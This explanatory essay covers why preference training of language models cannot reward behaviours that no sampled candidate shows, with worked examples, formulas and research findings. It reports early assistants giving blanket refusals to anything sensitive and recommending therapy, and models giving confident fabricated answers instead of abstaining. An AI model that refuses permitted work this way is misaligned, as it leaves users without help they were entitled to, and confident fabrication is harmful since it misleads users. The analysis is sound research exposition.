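# Why preference learning cannot reward behaviors that no candidate response exhibits

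## How preference training uses candidate responses

Preference learning trains a language model on comparisons between answers. Someone picks the best of two or more answers to a question, and training then makes answers like that one more likely, so nobody has to write the ideal answer. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the origins of RLHF to a convergence of economics, philosophy and optimal control. The method is appealing in practice because, as Lambert argues, both people and AI models can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can produce a good one.

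Answers have to be written before anyone can compare them, and usually the model in training writes them all. The person comparing can pick only from those answers, so even careful judging cannot select the best answer if it is not among them.

### One prompt through the loop

A language model generates text piece by piece, choosing each piece at random according to probabilities it computes, so the same prompt can produce different responses. Researchers therefore treat the model being trained as a probability distribution over responses and call it the policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

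Most policies go through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) before the comparisons start. In SFT, the model trains on example responses, called demonstrations, until it produces similar ones. Developers then usually keep a frozen copy of the resulting model, called the reference model.

Now suppose a tenant types: "Write a note to my landlord, the boiler has broken." The developer samples two responses from the policy. One is three civil sentences. The other runs to a page and threatens legal action in its second line. These are candidate responses, and all the candidates available for one prompt make up its candidate pool. A pool of two is common. The survey *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the standard set-up as a human annotator choosing between two answers that a language model generated. Here the annotator prefers the short note. (An AI model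 can do this job too, so "judge" is the safer word.)

The resulting record shows only that one response was preferred to another, not that the preferred response was good. Lambert notes that the chosen answer is often better than the alternatives shown without being correct in any absolute sense, and that sometimes every candidate is wrong. Some developers also collect the strength of each preference, but training may use little of this information. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, discarded the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally.

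The developer uses many thousands of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. Training adjusts the reward model until preferred responses tend to score higher than rejected ones. The gap between two scores represents how likely a person is to prefer one response to the other. The reward model can score any response, including kinds that no annotator compared, but those scores are extrapolations.

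In the last step, the policy generates new responses to a large set of prompts. Bai and colleagues used 137,000 prompts from their comparison data and another 369,000 generated by a language model. The reward model scores each new response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. After this training, the policy more often answers the boiler prompt with a short, civil note.

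The policy supplies both the responses that annotators compare and, later, the responses that the reward model scores. For example, a note about a broken boiler might be better if it gave the date the boiler failed and proposed two times for a repair visit. If the policy almost never writes such a note, annotators have no chance to prefer it and reinforcement learning has no instance of it to reinforce.

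The reference model is used in this last step. Reward models make mistakes, and a policy trained hard against one will drift toward responses that it scores too highly. Many developers therefore subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the policy's probabilities move away from the reference model's. The more weight the developer gives this penalty, the more it also keeps the policy close to the reference model's usual behavior, including any failure to do something useful. Bai and colleagues used a weight of only 0.001 and thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

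Developers can train once on a fixed set of comparisons (offline training), or they can collect new comparisons on the improved policy and train again (online training). Bai and colleagues trained online, updating their models roughly every week for about five weeks. They also ran a controlled test of whether the newer candidates helped, training two models on about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons each. The first model's comparisons all came from the original policy. The second model's came in equal parts from the original policy, from the best of several samples as ranked by an early reward model, and from the weekly updated policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second model.

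### Variants, and why the pool stays close to home

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on pairs of chosen and rejected responses, without a reward model. The pairs typically come from a stored dataset, so the only candidate responses are the ones in that dataset. Some of them may come from other models.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) still samples and scores responses, but it replaces the reward model with a program or an answer key. For example, the developer runs sampled code against tests or compares a final number with the known solution. This removes much of the scoring error, but the checker still scores only responses that the policy has sampled.

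SFT differs from the other methods because its demonstrations can come from any source. A person can write a response that the model would never have produced, and training on it will still make that response more likely.

Practitioners don't fill every pool with excellent responses from outside because models write in different ways, and comparisons between responses like the policy's own seem to carry over best to the policy. Data is on-policy if it comes from the model in training, and off-policy if a person, another model or an earlier version wrote it. For preference data, Lambert explains, people use "on-policy" a little loosely for responses from the current family of models. Lambert calls the need for on-policy data an important assumption and admits that it is not well documented, although some research supports it, as do the repeated collection rounds described in the reports on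 Llama 2 and early versions of Claude. The preference for on-policy data may well be right, but it means that a typical pool lacks behaviors that the model doesn't produce.

### Three behaviors that easily go missing

Partial compliance means helping with the acceptable part of a request while openly declining the rest. Suppose a user whose neighbor's dog barks all night asks for a complaint to the city council and something to put in the dog's food to make the dog ill. The first candidate refuses the whole request. The second drafts the complaint and then recommends a poison. A sensible annotator picks the refusal, and the reward model learns that refusing is better than complying on similar prompts. The user should have received a good complaint letter and a plain statement that the assistant will not help hurt the dog, but neither candidate did this. The statement is necessary because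 a response that supplied the letter and silently skipped the poison would leave the user unsure why it was missing.

Suppose a user asks when the tax return is due without naming a country, and neither candidate response asks a clarifying question about which country they mean. One candidate gives April 15, the usual date in the United States, and the other gives January 31, the date for online returns in Britain. Each date is correct for some users, and which response the annotator prefers will probably depend on where the annotator lives.

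The third behavior is abstention, which means saying "I don't know" instead of giving an answer. Suppose a user asks who was the second headmaster of a small village school, and the model has never come across this fact. Both candidates confidently give different names. The annotator cannot easily check either name and chooses the response with the more convincing prose. Annotators behave roughly this way in practice. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that lying is not helpful, but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and found that they often preferred responses containing web links that did not work. If one candidate had said "I don't know, but the county archive may have a record," the annotator would have had a better response to choose.

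These annotators correctly answered the question they were given, and their answers would pass an audit of label quality. The damage comes from the training signal, which favors blanket refusal in the first case and a confident guess in the other two.

### The hostage negotiator

Bai and colleagues did something close to the first example at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. They collected two kinds of comparisons, mostly using models with 52 billion parameters. For the helpfulness data, crowdworkers asked the model for assistance and chose the better of two responses at each turn of the conversation. For the harmlessness data, crowdworkers tried to provoke bad behavior (known as red-teaming), for instance by asking for help with a bank robbery, and chose the *more harmful* response at each turn.

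The conversation then continued from the chosen response, so helpfulness conversations tended to improve as they went on, while harmlessness conversations got worse. Anthropic chose this design because it wanted crowdworkers to be able to trick and exploit the models fully, which was necessary for other work on harmfulness.

At an earlier stage of the project, many of the policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, and recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure at all. Bai and colleagues attribute this to how easy refusal is. A reply like "I can't answer that" is probably enough for a very good score on a red-teaming prompt. It takes little skill beyond recognizing a harmful request, and it is hard to improve on. During training, the policy's harmlessness scores rose into the upper tail of the scores in the comparison data, while its helpfulness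 scores stayed in the ordinary range.

The researchers wanted a model that would explain why a request is harmful and perhaps try to talk the user out of it, which they informally called a "hostage negotiator". Their data made it very hard to train one. They report that beyond the first turn of dialogue, the models never learned what a sophisticated response to a harmful request might be like, because the comparisons showed only what to avoid. The limit to later turns makes sense because by the second turn the conversation already contained the more harmful of two replies, so annotators would rarely have seen a model follow up on a request it had just handled well.

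As a stopgap, Anthropic trained on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, which partly solved the problem. As of 2022, it planned a fuller remedy, which was to have crowdworkers choose the best response in harmlessness conversations too. In early attempts at something similar, crowdworkers found it confusing to provoke harm and reward its absence at the same time, and they made errors. Even without such errors, the plan would have changed only which candidate crowdworkers chose. The candidates would still have come from Anthropic's models, and if they were a flat refusal and a plan for the robbery, the refusal would have been the best response available. Repeated rounds might gradually have produced better candidates, but the weekly online collection had gathered 22,000 helpfulness comparisons and no harmlessness comparisons.

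The case is an imperfect example of a candidate pool with no negotiating responses. Bai and colleagues do not report how often such responses appeared. Crowdworkers were also told to pick the more harmful response, and they might well have judged a long, engaged attempt at persuasion more harmful than a curt refusal.

The original data collection has also since been replaced, as later sections show. By December 2022, *Constitutional AI* had described a successor method, based on feedback from an AI model, whose assistants were "virtually never evasive". The underlying difficulty remains, because developers still sample most of their candidate responses from the model they are training. How can a developer train a behavior that those samples do not contain, and how can an outsider tell whether the training worked?

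Preference training can also fail to reward a good behavior when the pool contains a good response but the judge rejects it. Bai and colleagues tested reward models on a pair of human-written responses to a question about how US presidential elections work. In one, the writer admits ignorance and suggests a web search. The other is a fluent account that puts the total number of electors at 270 (there are 538). The reward models scored the fluent account much higher. Adding more honest candidates would not fix this, because the fault is in the reward model. Missing candidates and a faulty reward model can worsen each other, though. Those reward models had trained only on model-generated responses, and Bai and colleagues suggest that this may be why the models misjudged human-written text so badly.

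## Why a response that is never sampled earns no reward

The reward model can score a response that was missing from the comparisons, but only if the response appears in the later samples, no matter how high its score would be. The details depend on the training method.

### What each method computes

Developers usually fit reward models with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns two scores into a probability. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two responses, then

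P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Only the difference between the scores affects the fit. Suppose annotators choose the blanket refusal over the dog poison 95 times in 100. The best-fitting difference is the logarithm of 19, about 2.9. Scores of 2.9 and 0 fit the data, and so do 102.9 and 100. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding Preference Fine-Tuning Through the Lens of Coverage* that one can at best recover the human reward plus an unknown constant for each prompt. The constant is harmless because it changes the scores of all responses to the prompt by the same amount.

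A third response, partial compliance, does not appear in this comparison, so the fit is equally good whether its score is 50 or −50. A real reward model will extrapolate a score from what it learned about responses with similar features. That score might be accurate, but it might also be wrong in a predictable way. For example, a reward model that has mostly learned "less help with a harmful request is better" would score partial compliance below the refusal.

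Most reinforcement learning algorithms used to update the policy are policy-gradient methods, the simplest of which is REINFORCE. For each response in a sampled batch, REINFORCE computes the change to the model's parameters that would make that response more probable. It multiplies each change by the response's reward and averages the results, so a response outside the batch contributes nothing to the average. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) notes that when the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one, the estimated update is zero unless the batch contains a correct response.

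Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common choice for RLVR, samples a group of responses to each prompt and replaces the raw reward with an advantage. Peng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Sampled Token*, give the formula:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If every response in the group earns the same reward, every numerator is zero, whether all eight answers are wrong or all eight are right. The prompt then contributes nothing to the policy update except through the penalty for drifting from the reference model.

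In best-of-n selection, the developer draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score, either to show to a user or to train on. If a good response has probability p, all n draws miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and the selector can then only choose a worse one. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) shows that good coverage, meaning enough probability on the responses a good policy would give, is necessary for best-of-n to succeed. It also distinguishes the case where only the final answer matters. There, the relevant probability is the total over all responses that reach the right answer, so no particular chain of reasoning has to be likely. Similarly, if the desired behavior is asking a user which country's tax deadline they need, p is the total probability of the thousands of ways to ask.

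For each stored pair, DPO minimizes

−log σ( β · [ log(π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)) − log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)) ] )

Here π is the policy's probability, π₀ is the reference model's, β is a constant that sets how closely the policy is tied to the reference model, and σ is the function 1/(1 + exp(−x)) from the Bradley-Terry formula. Only the chosen and rejected responses appear in this expression. The loss falls whenever the chosen response gains probability relative to the rejected one, even if the chosen response becomes less likely. Suppose both start at 10%, then the chosen response drops to 5% and the rejected one to 1%. The ratio between them rises from 1 to 5, so the loss falls, and 14 percentage points of probability move to responses that do not appear in the expression.

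### Waiting for the first success

Suppose a developer samples responses in groups of 8 and rewards only clarifying questions. If each response has probability p of being a clarifying question, a group contains at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁸.

| Probability per sample | Chance that a group of 8 contains the response | Expected groups per 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 57% | 570 |
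| 0.01 | 7.7% | 77 |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 8 |
| 0.0001 | 0.08% | 0.8 |
| 0.00001 | 0.008% | 0.08 |

If one in a thousand responses shows the behavior, the developer gets about 8 useful groups from 1,000 prompts. If only one in a hundred thousand does, the expected number falls to 0.08, so the developer will most likely get none.

When the response does appear, GRPO gives it a large advantage. If one response in a group of eight succeeds and scores 1 while the other seven score 0, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125)/0.33, or about 2.6, and each failure gets about −0.38. If half the group had succeeded, each success would have had an advantage of only 1. GRPO therefore reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one, and learning is limited mainly by how long it takes to sample the first success.

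The wait also explains why learning is very slow for a long time and then speeds up. In the simplest model of a policy, each response has its own adjustable score, called a logit, and the model turns logits into probabilities. The expected push on a response's logit is its probability multiplied by the difference between its reward and the average reward (before any division by the standard deviation). If one response gets a reward of 1 and all others get 0, the push on its logit is about 0.00001 when its probability is 0.00001, and 0.09 when its probability is 0.1. While the response is rare, each increase in its probability makes the next push larger.

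Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested this by rewarding several Qwen models for producing one exact movie quotation, with no credit for coming close. Qwen2-7B started with a success rate of 3.5%, made no visible progress for about 40 steps, and ended at 99.9%. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and reached only 10%. Qwen2-1.5B went from 0.3% to 0.7%. Qwen3-8B, the largest of the four, started at 0.00% and stayed there.

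Models differ in more than their starting probability, so the cleaner evidence comes from changing that probability within one model. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2-7B toward the quotation, which raised its starting rate to 29%, and trained another copy against it, which lowered the rate to 0.00%. After reinforcement learning, the first copy produced the quotation 99.6% of the time and the second was still at 0.00%. All four models showed the same split. However, training a model against a quotation may do more damage than never teaching it. The result is also limited to all-or-nothing rewards, since Clay and colleagues got much further with partial credit.

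Penalizing wrong responses shifts very little probability onto the right one. Peng and colleagues work this out for a single token, the small piece of text that a model chooses at each step. Lowering the probability of a sampled token raises the logits of the alternatives in proportion to the probability they already have, so the most probable token gains most unless it was the one penalized. In the tax example, penalizing an unusual wrong date would mainly make the usual wrong date more likely.

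A response that the policy samples at the start can also stop appearing later. Huang and colleagues construct a problem in which the starting model needs six draws or fewer, on average, to produce an optimal response. They run REINFORCE with exact updates, which rules out bad luck in sampling. The average reward rises throughout, yet the optimal response first becomes exponentially rare, and recovering it can take exponentially many steps. They call this coverage collapse. As probability moves from poor responses to decent ones, the best response loses probability too.

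A penalty for diverging from the reference model does not prevent this collapse, because any penalty weak enough to allow large improvements also allows the collapse. The proof covers one artificial problem, and Huang and colleagues expect the collapse to persist in realistic training but do not prove it. Still, the policy may no longer produce a behavior halfway through the run, even if the starting model did.

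### The ideal optimum and what a learner finds

Papers on preference learning often describe the policy that training would reach under ideal conditions. The derivation shows why a learner with a finite number of samples may find a very different one.

For one prompt, training tries to maximize the average reward minus β times a penalty for distance from the reference model:

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y)/π₀(y) )

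The sums run over all possible responses y. Since r(y) equals β times the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), the two sums can merge into one:

−β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / [π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)] )

The expression in square brackets is not yet a probability distribution, because it does not add up to 1. Let Z be its total over all responses, and let q(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z. The objective becomes

β log Z − β Σ π(y) log( π(y)/q(y) )

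The first term does not depend on the policy. The remaining sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from π to q, which measures how much the two distributions differ. It is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. The best policy is therefore q, which gives each response a probability proportional to the reference model's probability times exp(reward/β).

According to this formula, if the reference model gives a response exactly zero probability, its probability stays at zero whatever its reward. But if the reference probability is tiny but not zero, the exponential can make the response likely. Suppose the reference model asks a clarifying question one time in a million, and the question scores 1 point higher than every other response. With β = 0.1, the formula multiplies the question's odds by exp(10), about 22,000, and its optimal probability is about 2%. With β = 0.05,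 the multiplier is exp(20), about 485 million, and the optimal probability is over 99%.

So at β = 0.05, the ideal policy nearly always asks the clarifying question. If a developer draws 100,000 responses from the reference model, the chance that at least one is a clarifying question is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000, or about 10%. In the other 90% of cases, the developer scores all 100,000 responses without getting any evidence that asking a question earns reward.

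The formula uses the reward of every possible response, but a learner has rewards only for the responses it has sampled. Proving that a method has the right optimum is therefore very little evidence that it will find a behavior missing from the samples.

Does a language model ever give a response exactly zero probability? In principle, no. The model computes a logit for every possible next token and converts the logits to probabilities with a function called softmax, which takes the exponential of each logit and divides by the total. The exponential of a finite number is always positive. Every finite response, including pure gibberish, therefore belongs to the policy's support, the set of responses with a probability above zero. (Developers can create real zeros by telling the sampler to ignore unlikely tokens.)

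Support is nearly useless in practice because it includes every response. Effective support is more useful. It includes only the responses probable enough to turn up in the number of samples actually drawn, so it depends on the sampling budget as well as the model. A response with a probability of one in ten thousand is outside the effective support of a run that draws 800 samples but well inside that of a run that draws a million. The 0.00% starting rates in the movie experiment also depend on the number of samples. Clay and colleagues measured them on 10,000 samples, which is too few to distinguish a probability of one in a million from one in a trillion.

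### How much search is unavoidable

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) prove in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that, under certain assumptions, even a cleverer algorithm cannot find the rare response without drawing so many samples.

The coverage coefficient is the largest ratio, over all prompts and responses, of the optimal policy's probability to the reference model's. A high coefficient means poor coverage. In the clarifying-question example with β = 0.05, the optimal policy gives the good response a probability of 0.998, and the reference model gives it one in a million. The ratio is about a million, which is roughly how many draws from the reference model it takes to see the good response.

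The theorem concerns a learner that can only draw responses and ask for the reward of a response it has drawn. It may draw from the reference model or from any other policy in a family of linear softmax policies, which multiply the reference probability by the exponential of a weighted sum of d fixed features of the response. This is a large simplification, roughly equivalent to freezing a network and training only its last layer.

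The proof uses a single prompt with one hidden good response. An algorithm that can solve every problem of this kind must either ask for the reward of at least an eighth of all possible responses, which is hopeless for text, or draw a number of samples at least on the order of the smallest of three quantities:

- the coverage coefficient
- exp(1/(2β))
- exp(β²d/2)

With enough features (d of at least 1/β³), the last quantity is never the smallest and drops out.

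The learner can search for the hidden response in two ways. It can guess feature weights until it finds a policy that makes the response likely, which takes a number of tries exponential in d, or it can draw from the reference model until the response appears, which takes about as many draws as the coverage coefficient. The theorem's lower bound is sometimes smaller than that number of draws. With β = 0.05 and a coverage coefficient of a million, exp(1/(2β)) is about 22,000, so the theorem shows only that the learner needs at least about 22,000 draws, up to a constant factor.

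The result sets a minimum on how many responses the learner must draw, but the learner does not need a judgment on each one. Foster and colleagues give an algorithm for which the number of judgments does not grow with the coverage coefficient, although the number of responses drawn does. This matters when drawing a response costs a fraction of a cent and a human judgment costs dollars. An earlier method, which adds an exploration bonus to DPO, also needs few judgments, but nobody knows how to do its optimization efficiently.

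Searching one token at a time can also help. Suppose a good response requires ten unusual choices, each with a one in ten chance of being sampled. The whole response has a one in ten billion chance, but a learner that could get each choice right before moving to the next would face ten easy searches. Foster and colleagues prove a speed-up of this kind under an extra assumption about the form of the optimal policy.

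Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, find a similar gap in another linear model, where each prompt has exactly one correct response. If the reward arrives only at the end of the response, then on prompts where the starting model does little better than random, policy-gradient training may need a number of reward queries that grows exponentially with the response's length. The number grows only in proportion to the length if a checker can confirm after each token that the response is still correct. It is easier to imagine such a checker for arithmetic than for an honest admission of ignorance.

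For developers, the theorem's most important limitation is that its learner can obtain responses only by sampling from these policies. The theorem does not cover cases where a person or another model supplies the missing response. Its construction also has only one prompt, so it leaves out anything the policy might learn from related prompts.

Once good responses begin to appear, sampling from the current policy has an advantage. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studies DPO in the same kind of linear model. It compares learning from a fixed set of the reference model's responses with drawing a new batch from the improved policy each round. If the batches are large enough, each round improves coverage, which makes the next batch more informative. To reach an error of ε, on-policy learning then needs a total number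 of samples that grows with log(1/ε), while learning only from the reference model's responses needs a number that grows, in the worst case, with 1/ε². This gives some theoretical backing to the preference for on-policy data, which Lambert described as poorly documented. But the required batch size depends on coverage, so the first batch still has to contain some information about the good responses.

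### When the likely responses all score about the same

Learning stops for a prompt when all its sampled responses get exactly the same reward, and it can slow severely when the rewards are nearly equal. This can happen even when the reward model would give the missing response a high score.

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study reward variance, which measures how widely scores spread over responses drawn from the policy. They prove that as the variance shrinks, the time a policy-gradient method needs to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The proof assumes exact gradients, so learning would still be slow even if the learner could average over every possible response.

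This holds however accurate the reward model is. Reward models are usually judged by accuracy, the share of pairs they rank correctly, which ignores how far apart the scores are. Razin and colleagues prove that, for a simplified policy in which every response has its own logit, a reward model that ranks every pair correctly can train the policy arbitrarily more slowly than one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. Their experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters support the link between reward variance and training speed.

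In the village headmaster example, the policy invents a different name each time, and the reward model gives every name about the same score because it has no information about the correct one either. Suppose it would score "I don't know" a full point higher. If the policy abstains one time in a million, that adds only about 0.000001 to the reward variance. If it abstained one time in twenty, it would add about 0.05. The same reward model can therefore work well for training one policy and be nearly useless for another, which Razin and colleagues also prove in general form. Even if a reward model always scores "I don't know" above an invented name on prepared pairs, a developer still needs to test it on the policy's own samples to judge whether training will produce abstention.

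GRPO's division by the standard deviation does not solve this. If the scores in a group run from 0.61 to 0.62, the division scales these small differences up to advantages of ordinary size. The policy update then strongly favors the invented name that sounded best.

### How an unseen response can still gain probability

Training changes the probability of responses that were never sampled, sometimes by a lot. One reason is that a language model uses the same parameters to produce every response, so an update that makes one response more likely also affects others with similar features.

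Suppose annotators compare notes about a broken boiler and prefer those with one useful detail, such as the date it failed, to those with none. A model that learns "more useful details are better" will also raise the probability of a note with two details, even though the comparisons included no such note. Song and colleagues demonstrate this effect in a simulation with 100 responses described by 16 shared features. They generated 10,000 comparisons among 50 of the responses, excluding the best one. Both DPO and a reinforcement learning method raised the probability of the unseen best response, even as the preferred responses in the data became less likely on average.

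The effect depends on the comparisons providing information about features that the unseen responses share. When Song and colleagues repeated the DPO experiment with 500 responses that shared no features, the unseen responses again gained probability on average, but regardless of their quality. Behaviors missing from a language model's candidate responses may fall between these two cases. If annotators compare a response that gives the date April 15 with one that gives January 31, the two differ in the date but not in whether they ask a question, so the comparison provides no basis for extrapolating toward asking one.

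DPO can also raise the probability of responses outside the training pair, because when both responses in the pair become less likely, the lost probability goes to other responses. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term likelihood displacement for cases where the chosen response becomes less likely even though the gap between it and the rejected response widens as intended. In one of their simplest experiments, they trained the model OLMo-1B on a single prompt to prefer the one-token answer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes".

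This happens because of how the model represents tokens. Each token has a vector, and training on a pair pushes the model along the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. "No" and "Never" have similar meanings, so their vectors share a large component, which the subtraction cancels. The remainder may have little to do with refusing or disagreeing. Tokens whose vectors align most closely with it gain the most, and "Yes" can be among them.

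The same thing happened with full responses. Razin and colleagues took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most of a set of unsafe requests, sampled two responses to each request, and used DPO to train it to refuse more often. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so they used a reward model to pick the better one. After training, the refusal rate on the training prompts had fallen from 74.4% to 33.4%. For Gemma-2B-IT, it fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rate did not fall when they trained only on the 5% of pairs whose responses had the least similar internal representations.

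Training a model on pairs of blanket refusals is a risky way to teach partial compliance. Neither response in such a pair partially complies, and any probability the refusals lose may go to full compliance with the harmful request.

Neither route rewards the unseen response, because changing its quality while keeping the sampled responses the same would not change the update. If "Yes" had been an excellent answer instead of the opposite of the intended one, DPO would have moved its probability by exactly the same amount. Likewise, an unseen boiler note with two useful details would gain just as much if it also insulted the landlord, provided that the insult had played no part in any comparison. When training rewards a response, the response's own score determines the size and direction of the update, so training corrects a bad response only if it was sampled.

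The two routes can still matter because they can make a response likely enough to be sampled. In online training, the reward model will then score the response, and the reward can reinforce it directly. This may have happened in some experiments where behaviors emerged that the starting model had not shown. Offline DPO does not sample or score new responses, so a harmful response can keep gaining probability until training ends.

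## Testing whether the wanted response is missing or merely losing

Suppose that after training, a model still never asks which country's tax deadline a user means. The policy may have almost never produced such a question, so training had nothing to reward, or it may have produced several that the judge ranked below responses confidently giving a date. The trained model would behave the same way in both cases, but the fixes differ, and adding good responses to the pool can do harm if the judge ranks them too low.

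Before another training run, the developer can separate these causes by counting how often the policy shows the behavior, then prompting the policy for it explicitly, then giving the judge a good example.

### Counting the behavior in a large sample

To count how often the wanted response appears, the developer samples many responses from the policy and classifies each one. The samples should come from the training set-up, with the same system prompt, sampling settings and kinds of request. These details can matter more than the choice of model. *AM-Bench* (2026) tested AI agents on tasks with missing or ambiguous instructions, using several harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and standing instructions). In most harnesses, the agents asked for clarification 8.5% to 10.7% of the time on average, but in one called NullClaw they asked 26.6% of the time. The rates varied about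 twice as much between harnesses as between models.

A low sampling temperature can make a rare behavior look missing. The sampler divides each logit by the temperature before applying softmax, so a temperature below 1 favors likely tokens more strongly and makes rare ones rarer. If a single token decides whether a response asks a question or gives a date, asking might have a probability of 1% at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, the odds of asking would fall from 1:99 to 1:9,801, a probability of about 0.01%. At temperature 0, the sampler always takes the most likely token, so the response would never ask. Evaluations often use low temperatures to get repeatable results. A developer who relies on them may conclude that a behavior is missing when it would appear in about 1 in 100 samples during training at temperature 1.

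The developer might sample 300 responses and find no clarifying question. If the true rate of clarifying questions is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 1% and smaller when p is higher. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 1%. After n samples with no clarifying question, the 95% upper limit on the rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n once n reaches about 30.

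| Samples without a sighting | Upper limit on the rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Eight responses without a clarifying question are weak evidence that the behavior is missing, since the policy might still ask one almost a third of the time. Even if 300 samples contain none, the rate could still be 1%, which training could easily reinforce.

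Ruling a behavior out can take far more samples than confirming that it is present. A run with 1,000 prompts and groups of eight draws 8,000 responses. To show that such a run would yield less than one success on average, the developer needs an upper limit on the behavior's rate below 1 in 8,000. That takes about 24,000 samples without a sighting, three times as many as the run itself. Keeping the classifier on during training makes sense because the run may be the largest sample the developer ever gets.

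### Which prompts, and who does the counting

The limits in the table assume independent draws. Sampling one response to each of 300 randomly chosen prompts meets this assumption, and the limit then applies to the average rate over prompts of that kind. If the developer instead samples 30 responses to each of ten prompts, the draws may not be independent. In the worst case, the policy always asks on some prompts and never on others, so the extra 29 responses to each prompt add no information. The developer then effectively has ten samples, and the limit is 26%.

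An average rate can also fail to show whether training will work. If each of 1,000 prompts has a rate of 1%, GRPO with eight responses per prompt gets about 77 groups with mixed outcomes, which it can learn from. The average is also 1% if the policy always asks on ten prompts and never on the other 990, but then every group contains eight identical outcomes and GRPO learns nothing. Developers should therefore sample several responses to each of many prompts and compute pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled responses succeeds, for each prompt.

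The sample should include prompts on which the behavior would be wrong. A model that answers "Which country?" to every request would score perfectly on a test set of only vague requests. *CLEAT* (2026), which presents a method for training agents to ask useful questions, reports both how often agents ask when instructions are vague and how accurately they judge whether a question is needed. Methods with similar asking rates can differ substantially in this judgment.

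The developer also has to decide which responses count as the wanted behavior. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts responses to vague queries into three classes, according to whether the agent asks a question, states an assumption and proceeds, or shows no sign of having noticed the gap. "April 15, assuming you file in the United States" belongs in the second class. It is much better than a bare "April 15", but a classifier that looks only for questions would treat the two alike.

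Another language model usually does the classifying, and its errors matter most when the behavior is rare. If 10 of 10,000 responses contain a real clarifying question and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it flags about 110 responses, about 100 of them wrongly. A person can read all 110 in an afternoon. Missed cases are harder to spot. If the classifier misses one real case in five, the limit after 300 samples rises from 1% to about 1.25%. The developer can estimate this miss rate by running the classifier on responses known to show the behavior.

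### How often models ask clarifying questions

*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) provides the best-documented count of this kind. It used 575 ambiguous and 425 unambiguous questions from AmbigQA, a dataset whose annotators marked which questions have several plausible answers. Ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Qwen family answered the questions, and gpt-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, labeled each response as containing an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question.

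On ambiguous questions, the models asked for clarification between 0.2% and 4.9% of the time, and seven of the ten stayed below 1%. GPT-3.5 Turbo, at 0.2%, asked for clarification on one question out of 575. Claude Haiku had the highest rate, but it asked slightly more often on *unambiguous* questions (5.4%), so its questions had little to do with ambiguity. When Su and Cardie supplied relevant Wikipedia passages, most of the rates fell further.

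The labels are noisier than they appear from these small percentages. For GPT-4.1 on ambiguous questions, the judge found an answer in 99.5% of responses, a refusal in none and a clarifying question in 0.3%. Under the definitions in its prompt, the judge should therefore have labeled at least 99.2% of responses as answers and nothing else, but it gave that label to only 91.7%. At least 7.5% of responses therefore have contradictory labels, about 25 times as many as have the clarifying-question label. Clarifying questions were surely rare, but the labels are too noisy to distinguish a rate of 0.3% from one of 0.7%.

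The models are also old by the standards of late 2026. They include GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. Su and Cardie call the Claude models version 3.5 in the text but list version 4.5 in one table. Later measurements are higher, including the agent rates in *AM-Bench*. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that five models asked for clarification or refused on 33.7% of prompts from which the researchers had removed the referent, the thing the question is about. Rates for individual models ranged from 31.7% to 35.9%.

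These figures are not directly comparable, since the last one includes refusals and a missing referent is about as obvious as a gap can be. Even with such an obvious gap, the models answered about two-thirds of these prompts. The share of correct answers fell from 59.9% with the full prompt to 31.8%, while the share of wrong answers barely changed. So clarifying questions are no longer nearly absent when a prompt is obviously incomplete, but a developer cannot assume the same for a question that looks complete, like the one about the tax deadline.

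### Asking for the behavior outright

A low count shows only that the policy rarely produces the behavior unprompted. In the second test, the developer adds an explicit instruction, such as "If the answer depends on something the user has not told you, ask before answering," and samples the same prompts again. If the policy asks much more often, it can ask but usually does not without the instruction.

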